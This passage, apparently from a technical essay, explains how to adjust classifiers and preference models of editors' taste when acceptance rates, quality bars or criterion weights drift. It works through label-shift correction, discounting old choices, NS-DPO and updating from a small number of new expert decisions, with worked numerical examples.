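Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the version for more than two outcomes. Their method multiplies each outcome's probability by its new rate divided by its old rate, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is useful when researchers choose how many examples of each outcome to train on. For example, a model trained on equal numbers from four tiers might give a pitch probabilities of 0.40 for exceptional, 0.30 for strong, 0.20 for fair and 0.10 for limited. If the real shares are 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%, the corrected probabilities are 0.11, 0.26, 0.34 and 0.29. The most likely tier changes from exceptional to fair,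 although the evidence from the pitch is the same.

If nobody has published the new rate, we can estimate it from the new submissions, provided that label shift holds. Suppose the old model recommends acceptance whenever it gives a chance above 0.5, so it recommends only the strong papers. In the old record, it recommended 40% of the papers that editors accepted and 2.5% of those they rejected. If it now recommends 7% of submissions, the new acceptance rate r must satisfy

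0.40 × r + 0.025 × (1 − r) = 0.07

which gives r = 0.12. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that this method works even with a biased or inaccurate model, as long as the model can tell the outcomes apart to some extent. The worse it is at this, the more new submissions the estimate needs.

Saerens and colleagues developed a second method, which uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no recommendations. It starts with the old rate, corrects every prediction, takes the average of the corrected predictions as the new rate, and repeats until the rate settles. In the example, the estimate falls from 20% to 17%, then 15%, and eventually 12%.

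They tested both methods on artificial data in which two classes were equally common during training. When the first class made up only 10% of the test items, the repeated correction estimated its share at 14.7% and the simpler method at 18.1%. The uncorrected model classified 90.1% of the test items correctly, compared with 93.6% after the repeated correction and 94.0% after a correction with the true share. The repeated correction therefore achieved most of the possible gain, even though its estimate was too high.

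Label shift is a natural assumption in medicine, the source of Lipton and colleagues' main example. Pneumonia causes its symptoms, so the lungs of pneumonia patients look much the same on an X-ray during an outbreak as before it, even though there are more of them. An editor reads a paper before deciding on it, so her decision doesn't cause the paper's qualities, and there is less reason to expect accepted papers to look the same after the acceptance rate changes. If she has become stricter, accepted papers will be better on average than before.

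### When the bar has risen

Now suppose the journal receives the same submissions as before but accepts only 12% of them. In the formula for the bar and the criterion weights, raising the bar lowers every item's log-odds by the same amount. Call that amount δ, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turn log-odds back into a probability. The old log-odds were 1.39, −0.41 and −2.80, so δ must satisfy

10 × σ(1.39 − δ) + 20 × σ(−0.41 − δ) + 70 × σ(−2.80 − δ) = 12

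Trial and error gives a δ of about 0.92. The journal now accepts about 6.1 strong papers, 4.2 middling ones and 1.7 weak ones.

The label-shift correction was smaller, at 0.61, because label shift also changes the mix of submissions. Each 100 submissions would now contain 7 strong papers, 18 middling ones and 75 weak ones, and this weaker mix explains part of the fall in the acceptance rate. The rate could fall to 12% with no change in judgement if the journal received many more weak papers. The table compares the three explanations.

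| Explanation | Strong, middling and weak papers per 100 | Old model's average prediction | Change in log-odds | New chance for an item once at 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More weak papers, same judgement | 4.4, 8.8, 86.8 | 12% | 0 | 0.60 |
| Label shift | 7, 18, 75 | 17% | −0.61 | 0.45 |
| Higher bar, same papers | 10, 20, 70 | 20% | −0.92 | 0.37 |

The acceptance rate is 12% in every row, so it can't show which correction is right. The old model's average prediction for the new submissions can help, because it differs from row to row. With 100 submissions, that average varies by about 2.4 percentage points by chance, too much to tell 17% from 20%. With 1,000, it varies by about 0.8 points, which is usually small enough to tell them apart.

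We can correct the old model without choosing an explanation. We run it on the new submissions and lower every log-odds by whatever amount makes the average prediction match the new acceptance rate. In the example, this amount is 0, 0.61 or 0.92, depending on which mix of papers has arrived. Someone has to supply the real acceptance rate, because the methods for estimating an unknown rate can't detect a higher bar. If the bar has risen and the papers are the same, the old model still recommends 10% of them, and the estimated acceptance rate stays at 20%.

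The old model must also have been well calibrated. An overconfident model can match the new acceptance rate on average and still be wrong about most individual papers. Gong's smaller Qwen3 was poorly calibrated in management, so its developers should first recalibrate it on old decisions held out of training.

The same approach works for a tier model, which has more than one bar, if we know how common each tier now is. If only the bars have moved, the developer can adjust the cutoffs until the model predicts each tier as often as it occurs, without the periodic retraining that Gong and colleagues recommend to keep up with rising standards. Adjusting the cutoffs wouldn't have fully fixed their model trained on 2015–2020 papers, because misplaced bars probably explain less than half of the accuracy it lost.

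### Why changed criterion weights stay hidden

A change in what editors value may not be visible in new submissions or the acceptance rate. Suppose half of the submissions are like the earlier item A, which is more novel, and half are like the earlier item B, which is more rigorous. The weights on novelty and rigour are 1 and 2 in world 1, and 2 and 1 in world 2. The bar is 4 in both.

Editors accept 73% of the novel papers and 95% of the rigorous ones in world 1, and these rates are swapped in world 2. Both worlds have the same submissions and the same overall acceptance rate of 84%, even though their editors have opposite preferences.

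Any method that guesses the world from only the submissions and the overall rate has the same information in both worlds, so it guesses "world 2" with the same probability, g, in each. It's wrong with probability g in world 1 and 1 − g in world 2. These probabilities add up to 1, so a method that does better than a coin toss in one world must do worse in the other. Collecting more submissions may change g, but not the sum.

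The proof also works without the symmetry of this example. For any set of submissions and any new criterion weights, the acceptance rate falls smoothly from nearly 100% to nearly 0% as the bar rises from very low to very high, so at some bar it equals the rate the journal reported. Every set of criterion weights therefore fits the same submissions and the same rate. The rate can determine the bar only if we already know the weights.

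Statisticians have studied a closely related limit. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls a change in the items "virtual drift" and a change in the right answer for a given item "real drift". Measures calculated from the items alone cannot detect real drift when there is no virtual drift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument and tests it in two areas of risk assessment. When only the right answers changed, every warning measure stayed at exactly zero.

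A model's own uncertainty doesn't solve this problem, because the model calculates it from the same items. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) studies models that rank shares and proves that no combination of predicted errors can detect such a change better than chance. A model of editors' taste could likewise be just as confident after their taste changed.

Changes in submissions can still hint at changes in editors' tastes. If editors start to reward rigour, authors may send more rigorous papers, and a classifier that separates old submissions from new ones would detect the shift. But authors might also have become more rigorous because better software made it easier. The editors' criterion weights would then be unchanged, and a developer who raised the model's weight on rigour would make the model worse.

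More detailed acceptance rates are better evidence. If the journal reported separate rates for novel and rigorous papers, the two worlds would be easy to tell apart, since the journal accepts 73% of novel papers in one and 95% in the other. These rates are useful because they summarise new expert decisions.

Recent methods for adapting to changed preferences also rely on new choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, 2026) designed a model that infers someone's preferences from a small set of their comparisons, without retraining. They proved that a simple version can remain wrong about some people even with unlimited comparisons, and corrected this by adding each person's response times. The proof concerns their particular model, which applies one fixed formula to everyone's average choices. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the comparisons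 are varied enough, fitting it directly to one person's choices would eventually recover that person's criterion weights without response times.

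## Giving recent decisions more weight

The snapshot may already contain choices made with the editors' new criterion weights, even though new submissions and acceptance rates can't show that the weights have changed. If the editors changed their weights in 2022 and the record runs to 2025, its last few years reflect their current taste. A developer who knows the dates can make those years count for more in training. The record can't help with a change that came after the last recorded choice.

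### Scores that change over time

The basic Bradley-Terry model gives each item one score for the whole record. The dynamic version lets the scores change:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A(t) − s_B(t)))

*A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) traces this model to Fahrmeir and Tutz, who applied it to sports results in 1994. A football team's strength changes from season to season, so its results from ten years ago are poor evidence about its next match.

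Only the gaps between scores matter, so anyone estimating the scores has to fix their overall level in every period. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) writes the scores as positive numbers that add up to 1 at every moment. The estimates can then show that one item has gained on another, but not that every item has improved.

Teams play many matches, whereas a journal usually judges a paper once, so nobody can follow a single paper's score over the years. A developer can follow the criterion weights instead, because every choice is evidence about them, whichever papers the editors compared:

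P(A preferred to B at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_t · (x_A − x_B)))

Fitting separate weights for each month, though, might leave only a few dozen choices to estimate each set from. In practice, the estimate for one period also has to use choices from other periods.

### Windows and discount factors

A sliding window is the simplest way to give recent decisions more weight. The developer keeps only the choices from the last few periods and treats them as if tastes had not changed over that time. A short window gives a noisy estimate because it contains few choices, while a long one may include choices that no longer reflect what editors want.

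Huleihel and colleagues use a related method in their recommendation system, which restarts its learning at regular intervals. Between restarts, it occasionally shows users a batch of random items and groups the users by their ratings. If a user has moved to a different group, the system stops relying on its old estimate of that user's taste until the next restart. The method needs new ratings from users, so a developer with only a fixed record couldn't copy it exactly.

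A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gradually lowers the weight of old choices. A choice made k periods before the last period gets a weight of γ^k. If γ is 0.95, a choice from ten periods earlier gets a weight of 0.60, and one from fifty periods earlier gets 0.08. At this rate, the weight halves every 13.5 periods.

A discount factor means little without the length of the period, because 0.95 per month is only 0.54 per year. The discount also has to depend on when the choice was made. Tong and colleagues' label on a pair of papers from 2010 reflects citations up to 2025, but discounting by publication date would treat the label as fifteen years old. Counting only the citations from recent years would make more sense.

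### A complete reversal at period 81

Suppose a record covers 100 periods, with equally many choices in each. Until period 80, editors choose the more novel item A over the more rigorous item B 12% of the time. From period 81, their criterion weights are swapped, and they choose A 88% of the time. The new choices make up 20% of the data. With a discount factor of 0.95,

total weight of the new choices = (1 − 0.95^20) / (1 − 0.95) = 12.83

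total weight of all choices = (1 − 0.95^100) / (1 − 0.95) = 19.88

The new choices therefore have 65% of the weight. A model that learns the weighted average gives A a 61% chance, compared with 27% for a model trained on unweighted choices. The weighted model ranks the two items correctly, but 61% is still much too low.

The discount also makes the estimate noisier. By the same calculation as for importance weights, the record is equivalent to 38.5 equally weighted periods instead of 100. The table compares other settings.

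| Weighting | Weight on new choices | Effective number of periods | Chance the model gives A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All choices equal | 20% | 100.0 | 27% |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 29% | 92.4 | 34% |
| Discount factor 0.97 | 48% | 59.7 | 48% |
| Discount factor 0.95 | 65% | 38.5 | 61% |
| Discount factor 0.90 | 88% | 19.0 | 79% |
| Only the last 20 periods | 100% | 20.0 | 88% |

A discount factor of 0.97 is still too mild, because the old choices keep slightly more than half the weight and the estimated preference is still for B. Even 0.95 would have failed if the record had ended fewer than 14 periods after the change, because the new choices would not yet have outweighed the old ones.

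The window gives the best estimate here. It uses no outdated choices and gives a slightly larger effective sample than discounting with a factor of 0.90. But it works this well only because it starts when tastes changed, and a developer usually doesn't know that date.

### Estimating the whole path

Instead of estimating only the latest taste, a developer can estimate how it changed throughout the record. One approach is to give each period its own criterion weights but penalise large changes between neighbouring periods, by choosing the weights that maximise

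Σ log P(recorded choice) − λ × Σ |w_(t+1) − w_t|²

A very large λ forces the weights to stay the same for the whole record. If λ is zero, each period stands alone.

Another approach is to pick a date, weight each choice by how close it is to that date, fit the scores, and repeat for the next date. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) estimates scores over time this way, with few assumptions about how they change, and aims for guarantees that hold even if the Bradley-Terry model is not exactly right. The estimate at the end of the record matters most to someone who wants the expert's current taste, but it can use only earlier choices, while estimates in the middle can use choices from both sides of the date.

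Rating systems update their estimates as results arrive. Mark Glickman's chess rating system, Glicko, stores each player's rating and a measure of its uncertainty. The uncertainty grows while a player is inactive, so the next results move the rating further. In a simple version, where the score takes a random step each period, the best estimate eventually discounts old results by a constant factor per period. If the typical step is a twentieth of the typical error in one period's evidence, that factor is about 0.95. A developer who expects faster drift or has more choices per period should discount more heavily.

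Discounting works poorly when tastes change steadily in one direction. With a discount factor of 0.95 over 100 periods, the average age of the evidence is about 18 periods, so the model describes roughly the taste of 18 periods ago. A path model could extend the trend to the present, but it would overshoot if the trend had just stopped.

Yehuda Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009) gives another reason to estimate change directly. Koren modelled Netflix film ratings, letting each film's average rating, each user's average rating and each user's tastes change over time. He also tried discounting old ratings exponentially, but predictions were best with no discount. This was because old ratings still helped to establish which users and films were alike, even though users' tastes had changed. His model could follow the changes while learning from the entire record.

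### From direct preference optimisation to NS-DPO

Son and colleagues applied discounting to language models in non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO). It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices between two answers without first training a separate reward model.

DPO starts from a common training goal, which is to write answers with high reward r without moving too far from a reference model. Let x be the prompt, a an answer, π(a|x) the probability that the trained model writes a, and π_ref(a|x) the reference model's probability. The goal is to maximise

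average of r(x, a) − τ × (divergence of π from π_ref)

where τ sets how costly it is to move away. The model that does this best is

π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) × e^(r(x, a)/τ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, a) = τ × log[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)] + τ × log Z(x)

So training that makes an answer more likely than it was under the reference model also raises its implied reward. Now suppose someone chose answer a over answer b. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel and leave

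h = τ × log[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)] − τ × log[π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x)]

The probability of the recorded choice is σ(h), where σ is again the logistic function, and DPO minimises −log σ(h) summed over all choices. NS-DPO multiplies each choice's loss by a weight that depends on its age:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)

The choice dates from period t, and T is the current period, just after the record ends. A choice from the last recorded period therefore has a weight of 1.

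Suppose τ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. Then h is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 53.5%. The loss is 0.63, down from 0.69 before training. If the choice was made 20 periods before the end and γ is 0.95, its weight is 0.36 and its weighted loss is 0.22. It moves the model 0.36 times as far as the same choice would in the final period.

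The NS-DPO loss compares every choice, whatever its date, with one current taste. It treats old choices as less reliable evidence of what editors want now, and it doesn't estimate what they wanted ten years ago.

The same weights would work for a model that scores research ideas. For comparisons, the developer replaces h with the difference between the two scores. For tier labels, the developer multiplies each pitch's loss, −log P(correct tier | pitch), by the weight for its age. Weighting the labels could also update the quality bars, because recent labels reflect recent bars, but Son and colleagues tested only comparisons. Like importance weights based on how common an item is, the age weights might lose their effect in a large network trained long enough to fit every choice.

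### What the theory guarantees

Son and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret, which is how much less expected reward the trained model earns than the best model for the current taste. They separate learning error, which comes from having a limited number of noisy choices, from tracking error, which comes from using choices made under a different taste. Discounting older choices more heavily reduces tracking error but increases learning error.

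The proof sets a budget, B, for the total distance that the preference weights move over the record, and it assumes that the developer knows this budget. If weights move away and then return, both movements count. For a model with d features and T periods, the recommended discount factor is

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

With this setting, regret shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of choices. Standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences don't change. Halving the bound on regret therefore takes 16 times as many choices with drift, compared with 4 times without it.

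This rate holds if the budget B stays fixed as the record gets longer, so that the drift per period shrinks. If editors' taste keeps changing at a constant speed, B grows in proportion to T, and the recommended discount factor does not depend on the record's length. A longer record then adds almost nothing because the extra choices are old and have little weight, so the limit on regret stops shrinking.

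The proof also requires that the record include some choices from every period and that the model score answers as a weighted sum of fixed features. A language model that learns its own features doesn't meet the second requirement, so the support for using the method on one comes from experiments.

### Experiments with simulated change

The first experiment closely matched the theory. Son and colleagues simulated 20 choices in each of 100 periods, using eight preference weights. The weights stayed fixed for 33 periods, rotated gradually over the next 33, and then stayed at their new values. The trained models then predicted choices in period 101. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% correctly with any discount factor from 0.5 to 0.97, while ordinary DPO did worst. A 33-period window eventually did about as well as NS-DPO but took more training steps.

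The formula gives a discount factor of about 0.94 here, because the weights moved a total distance of about 3.14. A wide range of factors worked, probably because the problem was easy. A factor of 0.5 leaves an effective sample of only three periods, or 60 choices, but that may be enough to estimate eight weights. A language model judging abstracts has much more to learn, so too strong a discount could do more harm.

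The next experiments used Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. One used answers from people in different countries to survey questions on global issues. Son and colleagues used Americans' preferences for the first third of the record, then gradually mixed in another country's, and used only that country's at the end. They tested drifts towards Germany, Japan and Brazil, with a discount factor of 0.95. NS-DPO scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored the dates.

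Writing the date into the prompt didn't help much in that experiment. To use the dates, a model would have to learn from the examples that German opinions belong to the later periods, then apply that pattern to period 101, which was absent from training. The weights in NS-DPO directly set which choices count more.

The survey experiment used only questions on which the countries' preferences differed by at least 20 percentage points. This makes the effect of drift easier to see, but an ordinary record would contain many choices on which old and new standards agree.

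In another test, one reward model supplied the preferences up to period 50, 65 or 80, and another supplied them afterwards. Son and colleagues also varied the share of training pairs on which the two reward models disagreed. NS-DPO's lead over ordinary training reached 20 points when the reward models disagreed on most pairs and the change came late. When they disagreed on no more than 70% of pairs, the methods did about equally well.

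Son and colleagues describe NS-DPO's scores in this test only as staying above 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so its 20-point lead doesn't show that the discounted model had learned the new taste well. Part of the lead probably comes from ordinary training learning the old preferences and scoring worse than chance. The result is still useful for anyone whose record contains a recent reversal.

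Son and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which preferences switched from helpful answers to safe ones. There they set the discount factor from the known date of the change:

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − date of change)

For a change at period 81, this gives 0.76. A choice from period 80 then has a weight of about 0.004, so the discount works almost like a window that starts at the change. The result shows that discounting helps a developer who knows when the change happened, but it can't show how well the developer would do without knowing.

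They also tested a gradual change from helpfulness to safety and reported a lead of more than 10 points. But their printed formula mixes the two rewards in reverse. The preferences would jump to safety at period 33, drift back to helpfulness by period 66, and then jump to safety again. This may be a printing error that didn't affect the experiment. If the experiment followed the formula, it tested a sudden change instead of a gradual one.

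In all these experiments, the researchers created the drift and tested against the taste at the end of the record. Real editors' tastes may keep changing after the record ends. They may also change in only a few respects, and a model would have to find those changes among thousands of choices that look the same as before.

### Choosing the discount factor

Developers usually don't know the drift budget or the date of a change, but they can choose a discount factor by time-forward testing. With a record of choices from 2010 to 2025, for example, a developer can train on 2010–2021 with several discount factors and test each version on 2022. The developer then repeats this process, training through 2022 to test on 2023 and through 2023 to test on 2024, and picks the factor with the best average score. Testing that factor once on 2025 gives a fair estimate of its accuracy, because the developer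 didn't use that year to choose it. The developer can then train the final model on the whole record.

Each training run should measure a decision's age from the last year in its own training data. The candidate discount factors should include 1, which applies no discount. Half-lives are easier to think about, and they can be converted to discount factors with γ = 0.5^(1/half-life). With yearly periods, a half-life of two years gives 0.71, five years gives 0.87 and ten years gives 0.93.

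Trying dozens of discount factors isn't worthwhile, because most tests can't distinguish between close values. Suppose one version of a model is right and another is wrong on 15% of the test pairs. The difference between their scores then has a margin of error of about 2.4 points with 1,000 pairs and 7.6 points with 100. If the undiscounted version's score is within the margin of the best discounted version's, there is little reason to discount.

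Like any test for ageing, this one needs plenty of pairs on which the old and new standards disagree. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes such conflicts in a test of how well chatbots keep up with a user's preferences. It generates months of conversations in which some preferences change, then includes the outdated preference among the possible answers. This helps to distinguish a model that missed a preference from one that learned it but failed to update it. A developer could similarly use pairs on which a model trained on old choices disagrees with one trained on recent choices.

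The developer should also look at each year's results separately. If strong discounts do better only in the last test year, the editors' taste may have changed suddenly. A window starting at that change might work better than any discount factor. Even a careful test is a reliable guide only if the next few years resemble the ones already tested.

### When old decisions are worth keeping

Discarding old choices makes estimates of current taste less accurate when there are few recent choices and taste has changed only a little. Suppose editors preferred A to B 70% of the time up to period 80 and 75% from period 81. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in estimating the current 75%.

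| Choices per period | All choices equal | Discount factor 0.95 | Only the last 20 periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

When the record has only one choice per period, it is best to use the whole record, including the outdated choices. With a hundred choices per period, the last 20 periods provide enough data, and the old choices only bias the estimate.

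Son and colleagues recommend NS-DPO even when a developer isn't sure that preferences have changed, because it matched ordinary DPO in a test without drift. That test used 10,000 training pairs and 500 test pairs, so it could have missed a loss of a few points. The loss might be larger with a smaller record. If each doubling of Gong's management record adds about 6 points of accuracy, as roughly estimated earlier, a discount that cut the effective sample to 38.5% would lower accuracy by about 8 points. The discount would help only if following recent taste raised accuracy by more than that.

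Huleihel and colleagues found the opposite of what this argument predicts. Their recommendation system, which restarts and checks for changes, beat systems that assume fixed preferences even in data where preferences didn't change. But the systems may differ in other ways, and theirs keeps collecting ratings to replace what it discards, which a developer with a fixed record cannot do.

Recent choices may also be worse. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, the people whose answers to repeated cases were most consistent relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out which features mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taken shortcuts. A discount would favour their later answers in both cases. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent choices more weight when people have genuinely changed their views, and using methods designed for noisy data when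 the differences are arbitrary. We often can't tell which is the case from choices alone, so it would help to ask people why they chose differently.

### Weighting by more than age

A single discount factor reduces the weight of everyone's old choices. If three of a journal's ten editors have changed their taste, the other seven editors' old choices also lose weight, even though they are still good evidence. *PEARL* (2026) proposes selective forgetting for cases where only some users change. In one test, 75% of simulated users reversed their preferences over three rounds and then kept their new ones. Every method did much worse during the change, but PEARL was 3.6 points ahead of a simpler method by round 10, partly because it explored more during the change, which again requires new feedback.

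*PEARL* leaves out preferences that keep drifting at a constant rate, on the grounds that people's preferences settle after a transition. That may be true of many individuals, but it's less clearly true of groups, whose membership also changes.

A developer could also weight each old choice by how much it helps predict current ones. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses data weighting to train specialised reward models from mixed sources, and reports that it works on real human preferences. With a dated record, the developer could use the most recent year as the target. Old choices that still agree with current taste would then keep their weight, but if the target set is small, the weighting could favour choices that fit its noise.

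The reference model can also go out of date. DPO and NS-DPO both penalise the trained model for moving away from a fixed reference, which may reflect an old taste. *ATLAS* (2026) replaces the reference with newer versions of the model during training, provided that each replacement passes a check. Its theory suggests that when preferences drift, the total error can grow in proportion to time if the reference is fixed, and more slowly if it is replaced regularly. The theory covers a simplified problem and leaves out the check, so it is better evidence that a fixed reference can cause problems than that *ATLAS* solves them.

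*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies real choices instead of simulated ones. Its data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models without knowing which models wrote them. Many of the models are fixed versions that visitors judged over many months, so a change in their results can't come from a change in the models. It could still come from different visitors, different prompts or stronger opponents.

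Visitors can choose one of the answers, call a tie, or vote that both are bad. Votes that both are bad provide information about how good an answer must be for visitors to accept it, which choices between two answers do not. If visitors have only become harder to please, they will reject both answers more often but still prefer the same one when they choose. Giving older comparisons less weight would then waste good data. To find out whether visitors' preferences have changed too, researchers could train one model with all votes weighted equally and another with less weight on older votes, then compare how well they predict visitors' choices in later months.

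## Updating the model with new expert decisions

The old record can't show changes in taste that came after its last decision, no matter how a developer weights it. New expert decisions can, but editors have little time to provide them, so the developer has to choose carefully which questions to ask and make the smallest change to the model that fits the answers. Moving the quality bar changes one number, correcting the criterion weights changes a few, and full retraining changes the whole model.

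### What to ask

Accept-or-reject decisions show the expert's current threshold for acceptance. Comparisons between two items don't, because the threshold is the same for both and cancels out, but this makes them better evidence about the criterion weights. A developer who doesn't know whether the threshold or the weights have changed needs both kinds of decision.

A journal may already have a few hundred decisions made after the record closed. Most will be easy cases, so it usually helps to also ask editors about selected items. Editors should answer without seeing the model's prediction, which could bias their answers toward the old decisions it was trained on.

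### Repairing the bar with 100 decisions

If only the bar has moved, subtracting the same shift, δ, from all the old model's log-odds corrects them, as before. The developer now picks the δ that makes the new decisions most probable. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is

1 / √(Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ))

where pᵢ is the current chance that editors accept item i. A borderline item, with an even chance, adds 0.25 to the sum. A hundred of them add 25, so the standard error is 1/√25 = 0.2. An item with a 95% chance adds less than 0.05, and it would take more than 500 of those to do as well.

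Suppose editors judge 100 items to which the old model gave a 50% chance, and accept only 30. The estimated shift in log-odds is ln(70/30) = 0.85, with a standard error of 0.22. The standard error would be 0.2 if the items were right at the new bar, with half accepted, but these were a little below it. An error of 0.2 in log-odds changes a 50% chance to about 55%, which is a small enough error for most purposes.

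In the earlier example, the fall in the acceptance rate from 20% to 12% could reflect anything from no change in judgement to a shift of 0.92, depending on the mix of submissions. Decisions on particular items don't depend on the mix, so 100 of them are easily enough to distinguish a shift of 0.92 from no change. A four-tier model has three bars, and each needs its own borderline items.

A single shift is enough only if the criterion weights have stayed the same. As a rough check, the developer can estimate δ separately for the more novel and the more rigorous items. With 50 of each, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.4, so only a difference of about 0.8 or more would be distinguishable from noise.

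### Why criterion weights need more answers

Suppose again that editors give novelty a weight of 1 and rigour a weight of 2, and that the two weights then swap. If one item scores a point higher on both qualities, editors prefer it 95% of the time before and after the swap, so their choices between such items can't reveal the change. If one item scores a point higher on novelty and the other a point higher on rigour, editors choose the more novel item 27% of the time before the swap and 73% after it, so these choices can reveal the change.

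Every borderline decision says something about the bar, but a comparison says something about a weight only if the two items differ on that criterion. Criteria that rise and fall together are also hard to separate. The standard error of one weight is roughly

1 / √(n × v × s² × (1 − R²))

Here n is the number of comparisons, v is the average of p(1 − p), s² is the variance of the difference between the two items on that criterion, and R² is the share of this variance that the other criteria predict. Suppose v is 0.2, which means editors choose the favourite about 72% of the time. Suppose also that the items differ by one point in half of the pairs, so s² is 0.5. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 then takes 250 comparisons if the criteria vary independently, and 500 if R² is 0.5. With 15 comparisons and an R² of 0.5, the standard error is 1.15, as large as a typical weight.

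With so few answers, it's better to keep the old model's score and estimate a small correction:

new score = old score + Δw · x

The developer chooses the correction Δw that maximises Σ log P(new choice) − λ|Δw|², so the correction stays small unless the new choices clearly support a large one. This works even for a language model with no visible criterion weights, as long as a person or another model can score the items on the criteria.

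### Starting from a model of the whole field

*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of correction to adapt a general model to individual researchers. GPT-5.5 first scores each research proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The team then fit one set of weights for the whole field, using pairs of proposals that three language models had judged.

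Those judges could see what happened after each proposal, including citations and follow-up work. A "teacher" model with the same information revised the scoring instructions wherever they had led to mistakes. A separate check rejected revisions that revealed outcomes, and the researchers kept only revisions that improved predictions on other proposals. The finished system reads only the proposal and earlier literature.

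Seven quantum-algorithm researchers then compared 15 pairs each. The method used their answers to correct the field's weights, and could add conditional rules that apply only to proposals with certain properties. It tested each rule by leaving out one answer at a time, and kept it only if it fixed at least one wrong prediction and made no correct prediction wrong.

The adapted models scored 0.693 on ten further pairs per researcher. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right with the pair shown in both orders, and pairs on which the researcher was more confident carried more weight. The best alternative method scored 0.642, and putting the 15 comparisons directly into GPT-5.5's prompt scored 0.479.

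The personal answers contributed little to this score, because the field's model scored 0.680 without them and the gain of 1.3 points is about one pair out of 70. A version that started from random weights and the unrevised scoring instructions reached 0.670 after the same 15 comparisons. With differences this small, the test is too small to show how much either source of information matters.

Averages can hide the effect of adaptation on individual researchers. Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five, so any shared model must be wrong about one of them on each of those five. Adaptation raised the number of correct predictions from four to eight for one researcher and lowered it from seven to six for the other.

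The starting model still mattered after adaptation. When Fan and colleagues replaced their field model with the citation judge that Tong and colleagues had trained, the score after the same 15 answers was 0.644. With a general-purpose judge, it was 0.583. Fifteen answers may therefore not be enough to override what an outdated model learned from the old record. To apply this method to changing tastes, a developer could treat the current editors as a new researcher and the old model as the field's model, but the experiment tested only differences between people, not changes over time.

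### Putting recent choices in the prompt

A developer can leave the model unchanged and put the experts' latest choices in its prompt. This worked badly with GPT-5.5, but Sun and colleagues trained models specifically for this approach. During training, the model is given example choices from many kinds of people and learns to predict each person's next choice.

Choices alone are not enough for the simple version they analysed. It codes each choice as +1 or −1, averages the examples for each criterion, and multiplies the averages by numbers fixed during training. Suppose the items in each pair differ by one point on a single criterion, such as rigour, with weight w. The average choice is then tanh(w/2), which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. Quadrupling the weight only about doubles the average, because someone who already picks the more rigorous item nearly every time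 can't pick it much more often, so multiplying by a fixed number can't recover both weights.

If an editor's weights are 1 on novelty and 4 on rigour, the corresponding averages are 0.46 and 0.96. A multiplier that correctly turns 0.46 into 1 turns 0.96 into about 2.1, so the model will give rigour a weight of about 2.1 instead of 4. It will then choose an item with three more points of novelty over one with a single extra point of rigour, though the editor would usually choose the second. More examples will make the averages more precise but won't correct the multiplier.

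Response times help because people decide faster when one option is clearly better. The method assumes that evidence builds up with random noise, at an average speed equal to the gap w between the scores, until it reaches a threshold for one option. The average time is tanh(w/2)/(2w). Dividing the average choice by the average time gives 2w, so multiplying the result by ½ recovers every weight.

For simulated people unlike those in training, adding response times raised the simple model's accuracy from 78.3% to 89.1%. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 87.5%. For simulated people like those in training, both models were slightly less accurate with response times. Sun and colleagues also used real choices from 42 people, who chose between gambles that determined which of two foods they would get. For people held out of training, accuracy after 16 examples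 was 70.5% with response times and 63.1% without. After four examples, it was 60.5% with response times and 58.1% without.

The time an editor spends on a manuscript also depends on its length and on interruptions. Response times are more likely to be useful for short pitches shown side by side.

### Forgetting only what has changed

If only some experts have changed their minds, an update should not change the model's predictions for the others. *PEARL* does this with a system that chooses among language models' answers and learns from users' ratings. The system predicts how a user would rate each of four answers, shows one, records the actual rating and keeps a running average of its errors for each user. When a new error exceeds that user's average, the system lowers its confidence in its predictions for answers with similar features and tries more of them. Its confidence in its predictions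 for other answers stays the same.

The experiment used ratings from 1,500 people and simulated change by reversing every rating from some of them. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data.

| Method | A quarter of users reversed | Half reversed | Three-quarters reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.537 |
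| Model without updates | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Ordinary updates | 0.631 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| Updates and more exploration after errors | 0.649 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| The same with selective forgetting | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.667 |

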